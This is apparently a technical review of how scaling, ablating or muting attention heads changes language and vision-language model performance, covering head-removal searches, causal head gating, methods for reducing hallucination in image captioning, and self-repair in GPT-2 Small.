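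The penalty is the same in both directions, but attenuation stops at a gain of 0, while amplification has no limit. A gain of 0 changes the layer's output by the length of the head's vector, as does a gain of 2. In the normalisation example, ablating the other head raises the remaining shares by only 5%, while a gain of 10 on the useful head cuts the earlier stream's share from 0.905 to 0.286. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that a strong enough steering vector makes the output independent of the prompt, because almost nothing else is left after normalisation. A head with an enormous gain would dominate the stream in a similar way, though its own output would still depend on the prompt.

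Lu and colleagues used gains of 1.16 to 1.40, which are far from this extreme. Attenuation can still do harm despite its limit, since ablating many heads together can ruin a model. But if "safer" refers to the worst that one badly chosen gain can do, that limit is an advantage of attenuation.

### The case for leaving a head alone

A gain of exactly 1 is almost never best under the first-order formula, taken literally. Amplifying a head improves Δ if its expected usefulness is positive, and attenuating it improves Δ if its expected usefulness is negative. So if the remaining heads are weakly useful on average, as Lu and colleagues suggest, their formula implies that those heads should be amplified too.

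The reason to leave a head alone has to come from the cost of changing it. Let m be the head's expected usefulness given the evidence, which for the suspect described earlier is (1 − p) · b − p · a. With the curvature penalty included, the lower limit on the average improvement is greatest at

γ = 1 + m / k, where it equals m² / (2k).

With k = 1, a well-tested useful head with m = 0.3 should get a gain of 1.3, which guarantees an improvement of at least 0.045. A barely examined head with m = 0.02 should get a gain of 1.02, which guarantees an improvement of only 0.0002. That is 225 times smaller, and damage to some function that nobody measured could easily outweigh it.

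Tests of steering strength support this caution. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how well steered models predicted a million tokens of ordinary web text. Performance worsened whether they added or subtracted the steering vector, and in their theory the loss in performance grows with the square of the strength when the strength is small. They tested added vectors, not gains, but if gains behave similarly, even a well-chosen gain somewhat worsens general performance, and moving it half as far from 1 cuts that loss to about a quarter.

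The minimal-editing principle is therefore sound for heads the operator knows little about. But for a head that has failed repeated tests, the same calculation gives a gain below 1. If a and b are both 0.4 and p is 88%, then m is about −0.3 and the best gain is about 0.7. An operator who sets gains this way ends up with a mixed policy whenever the tests find such a head. Like an amplify-only policy, that policy leaves the unexamined heads at 1.

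## Removing a few heads to improve a task

Attenuating a head helps only if the operator can find one that hurts performance. Nguyen and colleagues searched for such heads, testing whether ablating at most three could improve a model on a given task without retraining. Unlike earlier work that pruned memory heads, they started with no theory of what the heads do. Accuracy rose by 1.3 to 13.1 points in all 12 combinations of model and task they report.

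### The two-stage search

The three models have about 3 billion parameters each. SmolLM3 and Qwen2.5-3B have 576 heads and Llama-3.2-3B has 672. For each model and task, the search uses two sets of questions with no overlap, a discovery set and a test set:

1. Ablate each head on its own and measure accuracy on the discovery set.
2. Keep the ten heads whose removal helped most.
3. Ablate every pair and every triple of those ten, which makes 165 combinations.
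4. Pick the single head, pair or triple with the highest accuracy on the discovery set. In a tie, prefer the one that spoiled fewer answers the intact model had right.
5. Fix that choice and compare it with the intact model on the test set.

For SmolLM3 this takes 741 runs through the discovery set, while trying every set of up to three heads would take about 32 million. The shortcut can miss heads that help only when removed together, because none of them would get through the first stage.

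Lu and colleagues largely chose heads and tested them on the same questions, which inflates scores. The separate test set prevents this. Suppose removing a useless head changes 10% of the answers, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. On the 374 discovery questions for MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, the score would typically move 1.6 points up or down. The best of 576 such removals would appear to add about 5 points, none of which would carry over to new questions.

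Earlier evidence that removing heads can help is open to this objection. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) removed single heads from four layers of each of four models and tested the models on 500 competition mathematics problems. Removing one head from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16 percentage points. The reported accuracies are consistent with 38 problems in that subject, so the gain is probably about six answers, and the head was one of 48 tried on the same problems. If removing a useless head changed one answer in five at random, the best of 48 would typically appear to raise accuracy by about 16 points.

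The paper's main method, SPRINT, is better supported. It learns from separate training problems which head to remove for each question. On new problems, it beat ordinary repeated sampling at nearly every number of attempts.

### Results on new questions

This table shows the test-set accuracy, in percent, of the intact and ablated models. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the task in HellaSwag is to choose the most sensible continuation of a text.

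| Task (test questions) | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (1,000) | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
| MBPP (500) | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |
| BoolQ (3,270) | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| HellaSwag (10,042) | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |

SmolLM3 made 44% fewer arithmetic errors, and Llama-3.2-3B improved by 6.3 points on arithmetic and 5.2 on programming. The other nine gains were between 1.3 and 2.5 points.

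The test sets differ so much in length that similar gains are not equally trustworthy. If an ablation changes 10% of answers, chance alone typically moves the score by 0.3 points on HellaSwag and 1.4 points on MBPP. SmolLM3's 1.3-point gain on HellaSwag is therefore solid, but its 1.6-point gain on MBPP amounts to only eight programs and could easily be luck. Qwen's small gains on MBPP and arithmetic could easily be luck too. That leaves nine fairly convincing improvements out of 12.

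It is less clear what improved, since Nguyen and colleagues did not work out what the removed heads do. They ran SmolLM3 in the mode where it answers without reasoning first, and a head that interferes with quick answers might be useful when the model does reason first. They also say they have not established how much the chosen heads and the gains would change with a different discovery set.

### A toy model of conflicting tasks

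Removing a few heads from a trained model can improve its performance on a task, which is odd because training is supposed to make the model as good as possible. Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation using a toy model that learns two tasks at once. Its inputs contain three features, U, V and W, each randomly set to 1 or −1.

- In task A the model sees U and V, and the right answer is b·V. It should ignore U.
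- In task B the model sees U and W, and the right answer is a·U + c·W. It should give U a weight of a.

The toy model has to use the same weight w for U in both tasks. Once the model has learned the right weights for V and W, its average squared error is w² on task A and (w − a)² on task B. The sum is smallest at w = a/2, so joint training produces a weight that is wrong for both tasks. With a = 2, the weight is 1 and both errors are 1.

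The model has three attention heads, and its weight for U is the sum of their contributions. Any split of that weight among the heads would give the same predictions, but Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random starting values puts nearly all of each feature's weight into one head. A head's contribution is roughly the product of four trained numbers, and each number grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three. If the numbers are all 0.2 in one head and 0.1 in another, those in the first head grow eight times as fast. The head with the early lead therefore comes to supply nearly all the weight while the others' contributions are still small.

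Each feature is equally likely to end up in any of the three heads, so the head that holds U holds neither V nor W with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. In that case, ablating the head sets w to 0 and changes nothing else. The error on task A falls from 1 to 0, and the error on task B rises from 1 to 4.

Nguyen and colleagues analyse only ablation. But the same formulas cover any other gain γ on this head, because the weight for U is then simply γ. Extending their example in this way gives:

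| Gain on the head that holds U | Error on task A | Error on task B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 (doubling) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose a head harms performance on task A and helps on task B. Someone who tested the model only on task A would attenuate the head, which would hurt task B, and someone who tested it only on task B would amplify the head, which would hurt task A just as much. Amplification has no advantage over attenuation here, and assuming that heads are not harmful on average doesn't help in choosing between them.

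Relative to the improvement on task A, small changes harm task B less than large ones do. A gain of 0.9 lowers the error on task A by 0.19 and raises the error on task B by 0.21, while full ablation lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 3. An operator who can tell the two kinds of request apart can avoid the harm to task B by applying the gain only to task A requests.

If the same head holds both U and V, ablating it can reduce performance on the task it was meant to improve. With b = 3, removing both features would raise the error on task A from 1 to 9.

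The proof shows that this can happen even when training is perfect, but Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that it is what happened in their language models. The toy model can't adjust its use of U to the task. A language model can learn to use a feature only when the prompt makes it relevant, which should prevent many such conflicts. The heads they removed may also be left over from incomplete training, in which case removing them would do little harm to other tasks.

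### Damage to other tasks

Measurements on other tasks would help distinguish these explanations, but Nguyen and colleagues report none. Their search breaks ties by "damage", which is the number of spoiled answers on the same task. They had four benchmarks for every model, so running each of the 12 ablated models on the other three would have taken 36 more evaluations. Without them, we don't know whether the ablated SmolLM3 that is better at arithmetic became worse at programming.

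In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) did measure other tasks, though they were looking for the heads a skill most depends on. They ablated random sets of heads, usually 1 to 5% of the total, and used regression to estimate how much each head contributed to the changes in accuracy. With 100 runs on Llama-3.1-8B, this method found mathematics heads about as important as those found by testing all 1,024 heads individually. The heads whose ablation was estimated to raise accuracy most would be natural candidates for removal, but Bair and colleagues used only the heads whose ablation was estimated to lower it most.

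Removing the top five mathematics heads cut accuracy on school-level word problems by 23 to 61 points, depending on the model, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points. Some heads are therefore specialised enough to remove with little effect on other tasks. But Bair and colleagues had first excluded a few "universal heads", which matter for many tasks. Removing one of these from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered mathematics by 81 points, programming by 63 and the general benchmarks by 38.

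Removing one universal head seems to produce the toy model's trade-off in a real model. Without head 3 in the first layer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.5 points lower in mathematics and 43.5 lower in programming, but 21.3 higher in language skills. The language score, however, averages a rhyming test with a count of the swear words the model produces when asked for some. Bair and colleagues note that models without a universal head often repeat themselves, and a model stuck in a loop could score well on the swear-word count. The damage to mathematics is more certain, since removing head 3 in the first layer also brought accuracy close to zero in three models in the SPRINT experiments.

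### Fitting all the gates at once

Unlike the two-stage search, Causal Head Gating, by which Nam and colleagues sort heads into facilitating, interfering and irrelevant ones, adjusts all the heads together. With G for a head's gate, it minimises

loss = −log P(correct text) − λ · Σ log(G / (1 − G)), summed over all heads.

The first term favours gates that make the correct text more probable. The second pushes the gates up if λ is positive and down if it is negative, and Nam and colleagues cap it so that it can't outweigh the first. They fit the gates with λ at 0, then run two more fits from that result, one with a positive λ and one with a negative λ. The shared starting point makes it more likely that a difference between these two fits comes from the second term and not from their reaching unrelated solutions.

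Three invented heads show how the two gates give each label its score:

| Gate with upward pressure | Gate with downward pressure | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | Facilitating | 0.90 (the second gate) |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | Interfering | 0.95 (1 minus the first gate) |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | Irrelevant | 0.91 (first gate × (1 minus the second)) |

On commonsense questions, 27.4% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation, about as many as for syntax. On mathematics, 39.0% were irrelevant.

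The "interfering" label was as unstable on these two tasks as on syntax. Across ten fits for mathematics, 14% to 47% of heads, depending on the model, were labelled interfering at least once, but at most 1.3% were labelled so every time. For commonsense questions, the figures were 22% to 56% and at most 0.6%. So there are few heads that one should always remove for a task. The benefit of removing a set of three heads, like those Nguyen and colleagues found, may depend on the particular state of the remaining heads.

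Nam and colleagues also used the gates to remove one ability while keeping a closely related one. They took six simple word tasks, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, and posed each either through ten worked examples or through a written instruction. For Llama-3.2-3B, they fitted gates on five tasks to make the model fail with one format and succeed with the other, then tested the sixth. When the sixth task was plurals, gates fitted to disable instructions cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%. Gates fitted to disable examples cut accuracy with examples to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also dropped to 21%, even though the fitting explicitly penalised such losses on the other five tasks.

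In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to reduce confident errors. They fitted separate gates for confident wrong answers and confident right ones. Among the heads that facilitated the wrong answers or failed to facilitate the right ones, they removed only the six to eight with the highest scores. Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.2% without these heads and 60.1% with them on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 4.9 points after the removal, compared with 5.7 under temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts the confidence without changing the answers. These benefits are small, and the accuracy varied by about 6 points between runs.

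Removing more of the candidates was disastrous:

| Heads removed from Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Six to eight top-ranked candidates | 61.2% |
| All labelled "interfering" for confident right answers | 42.7% |
| All candidates | 21.9% |
| All that facilitate confident wrong answers | 20.4% |
| Random set of matching size | 21.1% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The heads that produce confident wrong answers are evidently also needed for right ones, so removing them all leaves the model unable to do the test.

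Ren and colleagues use "interfering" differently, for a head whose gate stays high under upward pressure and falls under downward pressure, which is the pattern Nam and colleagues call irrelevant. The 42.7% is therefore not evidence against removing heads that interfere with a task. It does suggest that heads a model can do without in one fit may still matter on other questions. The random set was probably much larger than eight heads, since removing five random heads from the instruction-tuned version of this model lowered its MMLU score by only 0.2 points in Bair and colleagues' test.

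### From a few heads to hundreds

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) traced this change from benefit to collapse more closely in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They had StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, fill in missing pieces of Java programs. To choose heads, they grouped each head's attention patterns by shape and trained a classifier to predict from the groups whether the model's next token would be correct. The classifier was right 55 to 70% of the time, depending on the task. They then scored every head using a standard method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. The score was positive if the head's patterns pointed to a correct answer and negative if they pointed to a wrong one.

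Each task was tested with growing numbers of heads ablated, from 1 to as many as 800, on 1,000 prompts the intact model had completed correctly and 1,000 it had got wrong. The best result was for predicting the end of a line, where removing a few heads from the largest model corrected 271 more answers than it spoiled. For text strings, the best net gain was 112.

Katzy and colleagues describe the net gain of 271 correct answers on 2,000 prompts as a 13.6% increase in accuracy. But the model had originally got half of those prompts wrong, and in normal use that share might be much smaller. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the gain would be only 5.4 points if the ablation repaired 27.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled none of the correct ones. If it instead repaired 371 of the 1,000 wrong answers in the test and spoiled 100 of the 1,000 correct ones, the same rates would slightly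 lower that model's accuracy.

Performance improved whether Katzy and colleagues removed the heads with the most positive scores or those with the most negative. If a positive score meant that a head helps, removing such heads should have hurt performance from the start. The score, which comes from a correlation between attention patterns and correct answers, evidently doesn't indicate whether to amplify or attenuate a head.

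Removing more heads made performance collapse. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 720 heads, removing 100 heads with negative scores or 200 with positive scores was enough to cause this on text strings. On line endings, it took 200 heads with negative scores or 400 with positive scores. Past that point, the model got every answer wrong. Removing random heads, or heads with scores near zero, caused only a gradual decline.

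Katzy and colleagues suggest that a model contains several circuits, or groups of cooperating components, that can each complete the task. Removing a few heads might let a better circuit win out over competing ones, while removing hundreds would disable the last working circuit. They present this as a guess that needs more research. The explanation would fit the instability Nam and colleagues found, since a head could interfere with one circuit and belong to another. Katzy and colleagues also propose turning such heads down instead of off, but they tested only ablation, so their results don't show whether a gain of 0.5 would keep the early benefit and postpone the collapse.

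## Muting heads in image captioning

Image captioning researchers have tried both ablating heads and turning them down, and their results show what a gain slightly above 0 can preserve. They aim to reduce object hallucination, in which a caption names something that isn't in the picture. Most of the experiments use photographs from COCO, a dataset with human-labelled objects, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, a predecessor of LLaVA-NeXT. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

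The usual measure is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It treats an object as hallucinated if the caption mentions it but the labels don't include it. CHAIR has two versions, and lower is better for both:

- Sentence-level CHAIR is the share of captions that mention at least one hallucinated object. Despite the name, it counts whole captions.
- Object-level CHAIR is the share of all object mentions that are hallucinated.

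A model could get a perfect sentence-level score by naming no objects, so researchers usually report F1 as well. Precision is the share of mentioned objects that are really there, recall is the share of objects in the picture that the caption mentions, and

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

### Muting 15% of the heads in each layer

In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked the heads in each layer of LLaVA-7B by their attention to the image. They then compared four conditions: no change, muting the 15% of heads with the most image attention, muting the 15% with the least, and muting a random 15%. In a layer of 32 heads, 15% is about five.

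Muting the most image-focused heads roughly doubled the hallucination rate. Muting the least focused heads reduced it substantially, but the captions became shorter and F1 fell. Yang, Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the random condition, which would show how much of these effects comes from muting any five heads.

*MaskCD* (2025) mutes image-focused heads to get a degraded prediction, then contrasts it with the normal prediction to find words that the image supports.

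Yang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of F1 to muting the same number of heads in every layer. The 50 heads with the least image attention cluster in a few layers, so this approach also mutes heads elsewhere that were attending to the image well enough. Their method finds layers whose image attention is too diffuse and corrects the weakest heads there by mixing in the attention pattern of the layer's best head. This halved sentence-level CHAIR in LLaVA, from 47.1% to 23.4%, but F1 still fell from 77.2% to 74.9%, so choosing the layers more carefully didn't remove the trade-off.

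### Why shorter captions score better

Suppose a picture contains six objects and a model names five. The first three are obvious, with a 5% chance of error each, and the last two are guesses, with a 20% chance each. An intervention that only makes the model stop after three objects has these effects:

| Measure | Five objects named | Three objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Object-level CHAIR | 11% | 5% |
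| Sentence-level CHAIR | 45% | 14% |
| F1 | 81% | 63% |

Both CHAIR scores improve greatly, although the model recognises objects no better than before. Even if every object mention were equally likely to be wrong, shorter captions would improve the sentence-level score because they contain fewer mentions.

Real captions show the same effect. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) had the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B describe the same 400 photographs under three length limits:

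| Token limit | Average words | Sentence-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 28.0% | 10.7% |
| 80 | 60.8 | 36.5% | 13.8% |
| 128 | 84.2 | 51.3% | 17.9% |

Halving the limit cut sentence-level CHAIR by 45% without changing any heads. If object mentions are spread evenly over the words, about 28% of mentions in the last 35 words were hallucinated, compared with 11% in the first 50.

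F1 only partly corrects for this, because a gain in precision can hide a loss in recall. Yes-or-no questions are a better check because answer length hardly matters. The questions in the POPE benchmark, for example, are about whether a particular object is in the image.

### SPIN: muting whole heads

Sarkar, Che and colleagues (2025) turned muting the heads that attend least to the image into a practical method, SPIN, in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression*. For every new token, SPIN ranks the heads in each layer by their attention to the image, leaves the top ones at a gain of 1, and gives the rest a gain of 0 or slightly above. It needs no extra run of the model, so captioning is almost as fast as normal.

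In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 5% of the heads in every layer were muted, which is one or two heads per layer. In Qwen-VL, 30% of the heads in the first 20 layers were muted.

| Model | Gain on muted heads | Sentence-level CHAIR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1 (unmodified) | 44.4% | 77.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.08 | 26.4% | 77.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.01 | 16.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 1 (unmodified) | 46.2% | 76.5% |
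| Qwen-VL | 0.08 | 29.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 0.001 | 24.8% | 76.7% |

In LLaVA, a gain of 0.08 kept about two-thirds of the reduction in hallucination and nearly all of the F1. This is good evidence that turning heads almost off can be better than removing them, though a gain this low is very close to ablation.

The captions lost some detail even though F1 held steady. If precision is roughly 1 minus object-level CHAIR, LLaVA's recall fell from about 70% to 67% at a gain of 0.08 and to 62% at 0.01. Sarkar and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the captions out of 10. LLaVA's accuracy score rose from 6.50 to 7.19, while its detail score fell from 6.83 to 6.12. The detail score fell by about as much as the accuracy score rose, although they describe the detail as close to the original.

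In MiniGPT-4, another model that takes images, muting sometimes caused repetition and increased the average caption length from 84 words to as many as 321. A penalty on repeated words stopped the repetition but shortened captions to about 43 words, half the normal length. The reported drop in sentence-level CHAIR from 31.4% to 17.6% was measured on captions about this short.

The POPE results are more convincing, since brevity can't explain them. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 88.2% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 85.1% to 88.5% in the 13B version. But Sarkar and colleagues used different settings for these questions, muting 20% of the heads in the smaller model, so the results don't show that the intervention used for captions improved object recognition.

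It is also unclear why SPIN works. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, muting heads only after the first three layers left sentence-level CHAIR at 42.0%, so nearly all the benefit came from a few heads in those first layers. Which heads are muted does matter, because muting 25% of them according to the size of their keys left the score at 44.6%. But the score varied erratically with the number of muted heads. In the 13B model, muting 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of heads in all layers gave scores of 45.8%, 29.6%, 41.6% and 36.0%, compared with 41.4% for the unmodified model. Sarkar and colleagues picked the best settings from such sweeps and reported the same scores as their main results, which therefore probably overstate the benefit on new photographs.

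Attempts by other groups to replicate the results support this caution. Yang, Zhang and colleagues saw a similar reduction in LLaVA, from 47.1% to 29.0%, but none in InstructBLIP. Sandhu and colleagues found SPIN slightly worse than the unmodified LLaVA when captions were limited to 64 or 80 tokens. At 128 tokens, sentence-level CHAIR fell from 51.3% to 47.5% while object-level CHAIR didn't change. The captions were also six words shorter, which alone would be expected to produce this pattern.

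Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that SPIN cut the accuracy of Shikra, another image model, from 80.8% to 64.7% on POPE's questions about randomly chosen objects. Sarkar and colleagues had reported a small rise on the same type of question. Sarkar and colleagues muted 20% of Shikra's heads for questions and at least 40% for captions, so applying the caption settings to questions might explain the drop.

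### Muting only what a head takes from the text

A head that attends mostly to text may still carry useful information from the image, and muting the whole head removes both kinds of information. Two groups tried to separate them.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) chose heads by the effect of ablating them instead of by their attention. They ablated each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads in turn on 1,500 photographs and measured how far the probability of each object word dropped. A head's score is the average drop for hallucinated words minus the average drop for real ones. A head whose ablation lowers the probability of both kinds by 0.10 scores 0, because it supports object words in general. If ablation instead lowers hallucinated words by 0.10 and real ones by 0.02, the head scores 0.08 and is a better target for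 muting. They report that scoring heads on hallucinated words alone worked poorly.

The top 20 heads lie mostly in the middle and later layers and attend 4.75 times as much to text as to the image. Whenever one of them gives more than 40% of its attention to text, the method sets its text weights to 0 and leaves its image weights unchanged. LLaVA's score on a mixed test of skills such as recognition and reading text in images rose from 31.4 to 34.3, so the intervention apparently did no general harm. The same heads were also good targets on a second set of photographs containing objects that COCO doesn't cover.

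Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, choose heads afresh for every token. They split each head's output into the part that comes from image tokens and the part that comes from text tokens, and give each its own gain:

head output = g_image · O_image + g_text · O_text.

One gradient computation estimates how much the text part and the image part each raise or lower the score of the word the model is about to write. The method acts only when one part raises the score and the other lowers it, and only on the most text-driven heads. It sets g_text between 0 and 0.5 if the text part raises the score, and between 0.5 and 1 if the image part does. The gain on the image part stays at 1.

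Suppose the text part of a head adds 1.0 to the score of "chair" and the image part subtracts 0.4. Muting the whole head lowers the score by only 0.6, because it also removes the image part's evidence against a chair. Muting only the text part keeps that evidence and lowers the score by 1.0.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method reduced hallucination while recall rose from 77.3% to 77.8% and average caption length rose from 93.4 to 98.1, so shorter captions can't explain the improvement. Average accuracy on POPE also rose, from 81.4% to 87.7%. However, each token takes 2.27 times as long to generate.

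It is less certain that disagreement explains the benefit. Treating only the heads whose text part favours the word achieved 97% of the reduction in sentence-level CHAIR, and treating only the heads whose text part opposes it achieved 95%. Since either group alone achieves almost the full reduction, the benefit may come from reducing the influence of text in general. Muting the text part of heads that are equally text-driven, but whose two parts agree, would help show whether disagreement matters.

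### Amplifying the heads that use the image

He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*, score each head by how much its output changes when the image is removed. Instead of muting heads, they amplify the most sensitive ones, which adds negligible running time. Their score can detect heads that measuring attention mass on image tokens would miss, because a head may read a text token into which an earlier layer has copied information from the image.

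Attention to the image is also an uncertain sign of whether an object is real or hallucinated. *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports that both kinds of object receive equally strong image attention in the middle and later layers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues had earlier found lower image attention for hallucinated objects in every layer of MiniGPT-4 and Shikra.

One possible reason is that some of this attention is useless. In *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found background image tokens that attract a lot of attention. When projected onto words, these tokens map to the same few meaningless words in layer after layer. They select heads by their attention to the remaining image tokens, then raise these heads' attention weights on the image by a multiple of the layer's average. They don't lower the text weights to compensate, so the effect is closer to a gain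 above 1 on the image part than to an ordinary shift of attention.

The table compares the methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The unmodified model's scores differ because the groups used different photographs and length limits, so the table doesn't give a precise ranking of the methods.

| Method | Change to chosen heads | Sentence-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | Whole head at 0.08 | 44.4% → 26.4% | 12.3% → 7.6% |
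| Yang, Li and colleagues | Text part at 0 | 51.8% → 29.6% | 13.3% → 8.0% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Text part between 0 and 1 | 52.8% → 34.2% | 15.9% → 11.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Image part strengthened | 48.2% → 18.2% | 14.2% → 3.8% |

Amplification can evidently reduce hallucination at least as much as suppression, but it too has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues' method lowered Shikra's F1 from 75.4% to 71.8%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, F1 stayed near 76.5%, but recall fell by about 5 points, by the same rough calculation as for SPIN.

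Yang, Li and colleagues came closest to testing both directions on the same heads. On 500 photographs, they multiplied the text weights of their hallucination heads by factors from 1 down to 0, and separately multiplied the image weights by factors up to 3.5. Lowering the text weights reduced object-level CHAIR, far more than the same change to random heads did. Raising the image weights had no effect. Setting the text weights to 0 also slightly lowered BLEU, so their final method zeroes them only when a head relies heavily on text.

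They suggest that text tokens contribute directions to the output that no mixture of image tokens can reproduce or cancel. A simpler explanation is that these heads attend 4.75 times as much to text as to the image, so removing the text weight is nearly twice as large a change as multiplying the image weight by 3.5. Another is that the heads may extract little of use from the image, since they selected them for promoting hallucinated words. An amplify-only policy, like the one Lu and colleagues used for reasoning models, would select different heads.

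Muting image-focused heads, by contrast, doubled hallucination in the four-way experiment, and strengthening a similar group reduced it in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Whether to mute or strengthen a head therefore seems to depend on the head, as the usefulness formula predicts.

### Controls for head choice and caption length

Sandhu and colleagues used training instead of a fixed gain, but they ran controls that most of the other studies lack. They ranked LLaVA-1.5-7B's heads by how much their image attention drops around hallucinated words. They then ablated candidates one at a time and kept the 32 heads that most affected the probability of those words.

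Their method acts on these heads in two ways. First, they trained a small LoRA adapter to prefer COCO's human-written captions to the model's own hallucinated ones. Second, a controller monitors the heads' average image attention while the model writes. When the average is below 8%, the controller lowers the score of every object word by 10 times the shortfall. At an average of 3%, for instance, it subtracts 0.5, which multiplies the odds of each object word against other words by about 0.61.

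| Intervention | Sentence-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61.1 |
| Adapter | 26.5% | 10.4% | 27.6 |
| Controller | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62.1 |
| Both | 23.0% | 9.6% | 29.6 |

With both parts, the captions were half as long and recall fell from 78% to 70%.

For the first control, Sandhu and colleagues trained an identical adapter on 32 random heads, with the same number in each layer. On a separate set of 200 photographs, sentence-level CHAIR was 40.0% with the random heads, no better than without an adapter, and 10.0% with the selected ones. The choice of heads therefore matters, but the human captions were shorter than the model's, so training also encouraged shorter captions. The paper gives no caption lengths for this control, and adapting the selected heads may simply shorten captions more.

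The second control compared the methods under equal token limits. With both parts, sentence-level CHAIR stayed near 22% at every limit while the unmodified model's rose, so the relative reduction grew from 23% at 64 tokens to 58% at 128. Sandhu and colleagues conclude that cutting captions off can't explain the whole effect. But they acknowledge that their method's captions were still much shorter within each limit, and they call a comparison at matched lengths the most important missing control.

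The paper's data allow a rough comparison at similar caption lengths. With heads muted, captions averaged 43.7 words at the 128-token limit, close to the unmodified model's 49.5 words at the 64-token limit. Sentence-level CHAIR was 21.5% with muting and 28.0% without. Object-level CHAIR was 9.2% and 10.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the 58% reduction therefore disappears when the lengths are similar, although a caption cut off at a limit isn't quite the same as a short complete one.

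Even these figures need some caution. With the adapter alone, sentence-level CHAIR fell from 26.5% to 22.3% when the caption limit rose from 80 to 128 tokens. If the model always picks the most probable next word, a higher limit can only add words to the end of a caption, which can't remove a hallucinated object, so the runs must have differed in some other way.

The controller was the only part that didn't shorten captions. Used alone, it lowered sentence-level CHAIR by 6 points at the 80-token limit but by only 2 at the 128-token limit, and its effect on object-level CHAIR was too small to distinguish from chance.

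## Compensation and hidden functions when a head is weakened

A gain on one head changes the residual stream that every later layer receives, and later layers often compensate for part of the change. This self-repair can hide how much a head was contributing. Researchers first described it in 2022, while tracing how GPT-2 Small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes a sentence about two people.

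### How GPT-2 Small completes a name

GPT-2 Small should write "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used path patching, the test that PH3 later applied to facts, and found 26 heads that together take three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Others carry this information to the last word and turn the next group's attention away from "John".
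3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The measure of success is the score gap, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The gap averages 3.56 over sentences of this form, and the model scores the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

Three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, contribute most to the gap. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all three with its average over similar sentences about other people, the gap fell by only 5%. They found that eight other heads, which they call backup name movers, now pushed towards the right name. In the intact model, only four of the eight behave much like name movers, while two copy both names equally and one mostly copies the wrong name.

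The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower that name's score. An operator who ranked heads by projection onto answer words, hoping to improve answers to such sentences, would attenuate these two first. Wang and colleagues guessed that the two heads might help by keeping the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

### What head 10.7 does in ordinary text

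McDougall and colleagues tested this on text like GPT-2's training data. They found that the main job of head 10.7 is copy suppression, which works like this in the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love", a word that has already appeared.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes room for "war".

The head's weights fit this account. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a word makes that word one of the ten whose scores the head lowers most. For 96% of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a word, the head's query matches that word best.

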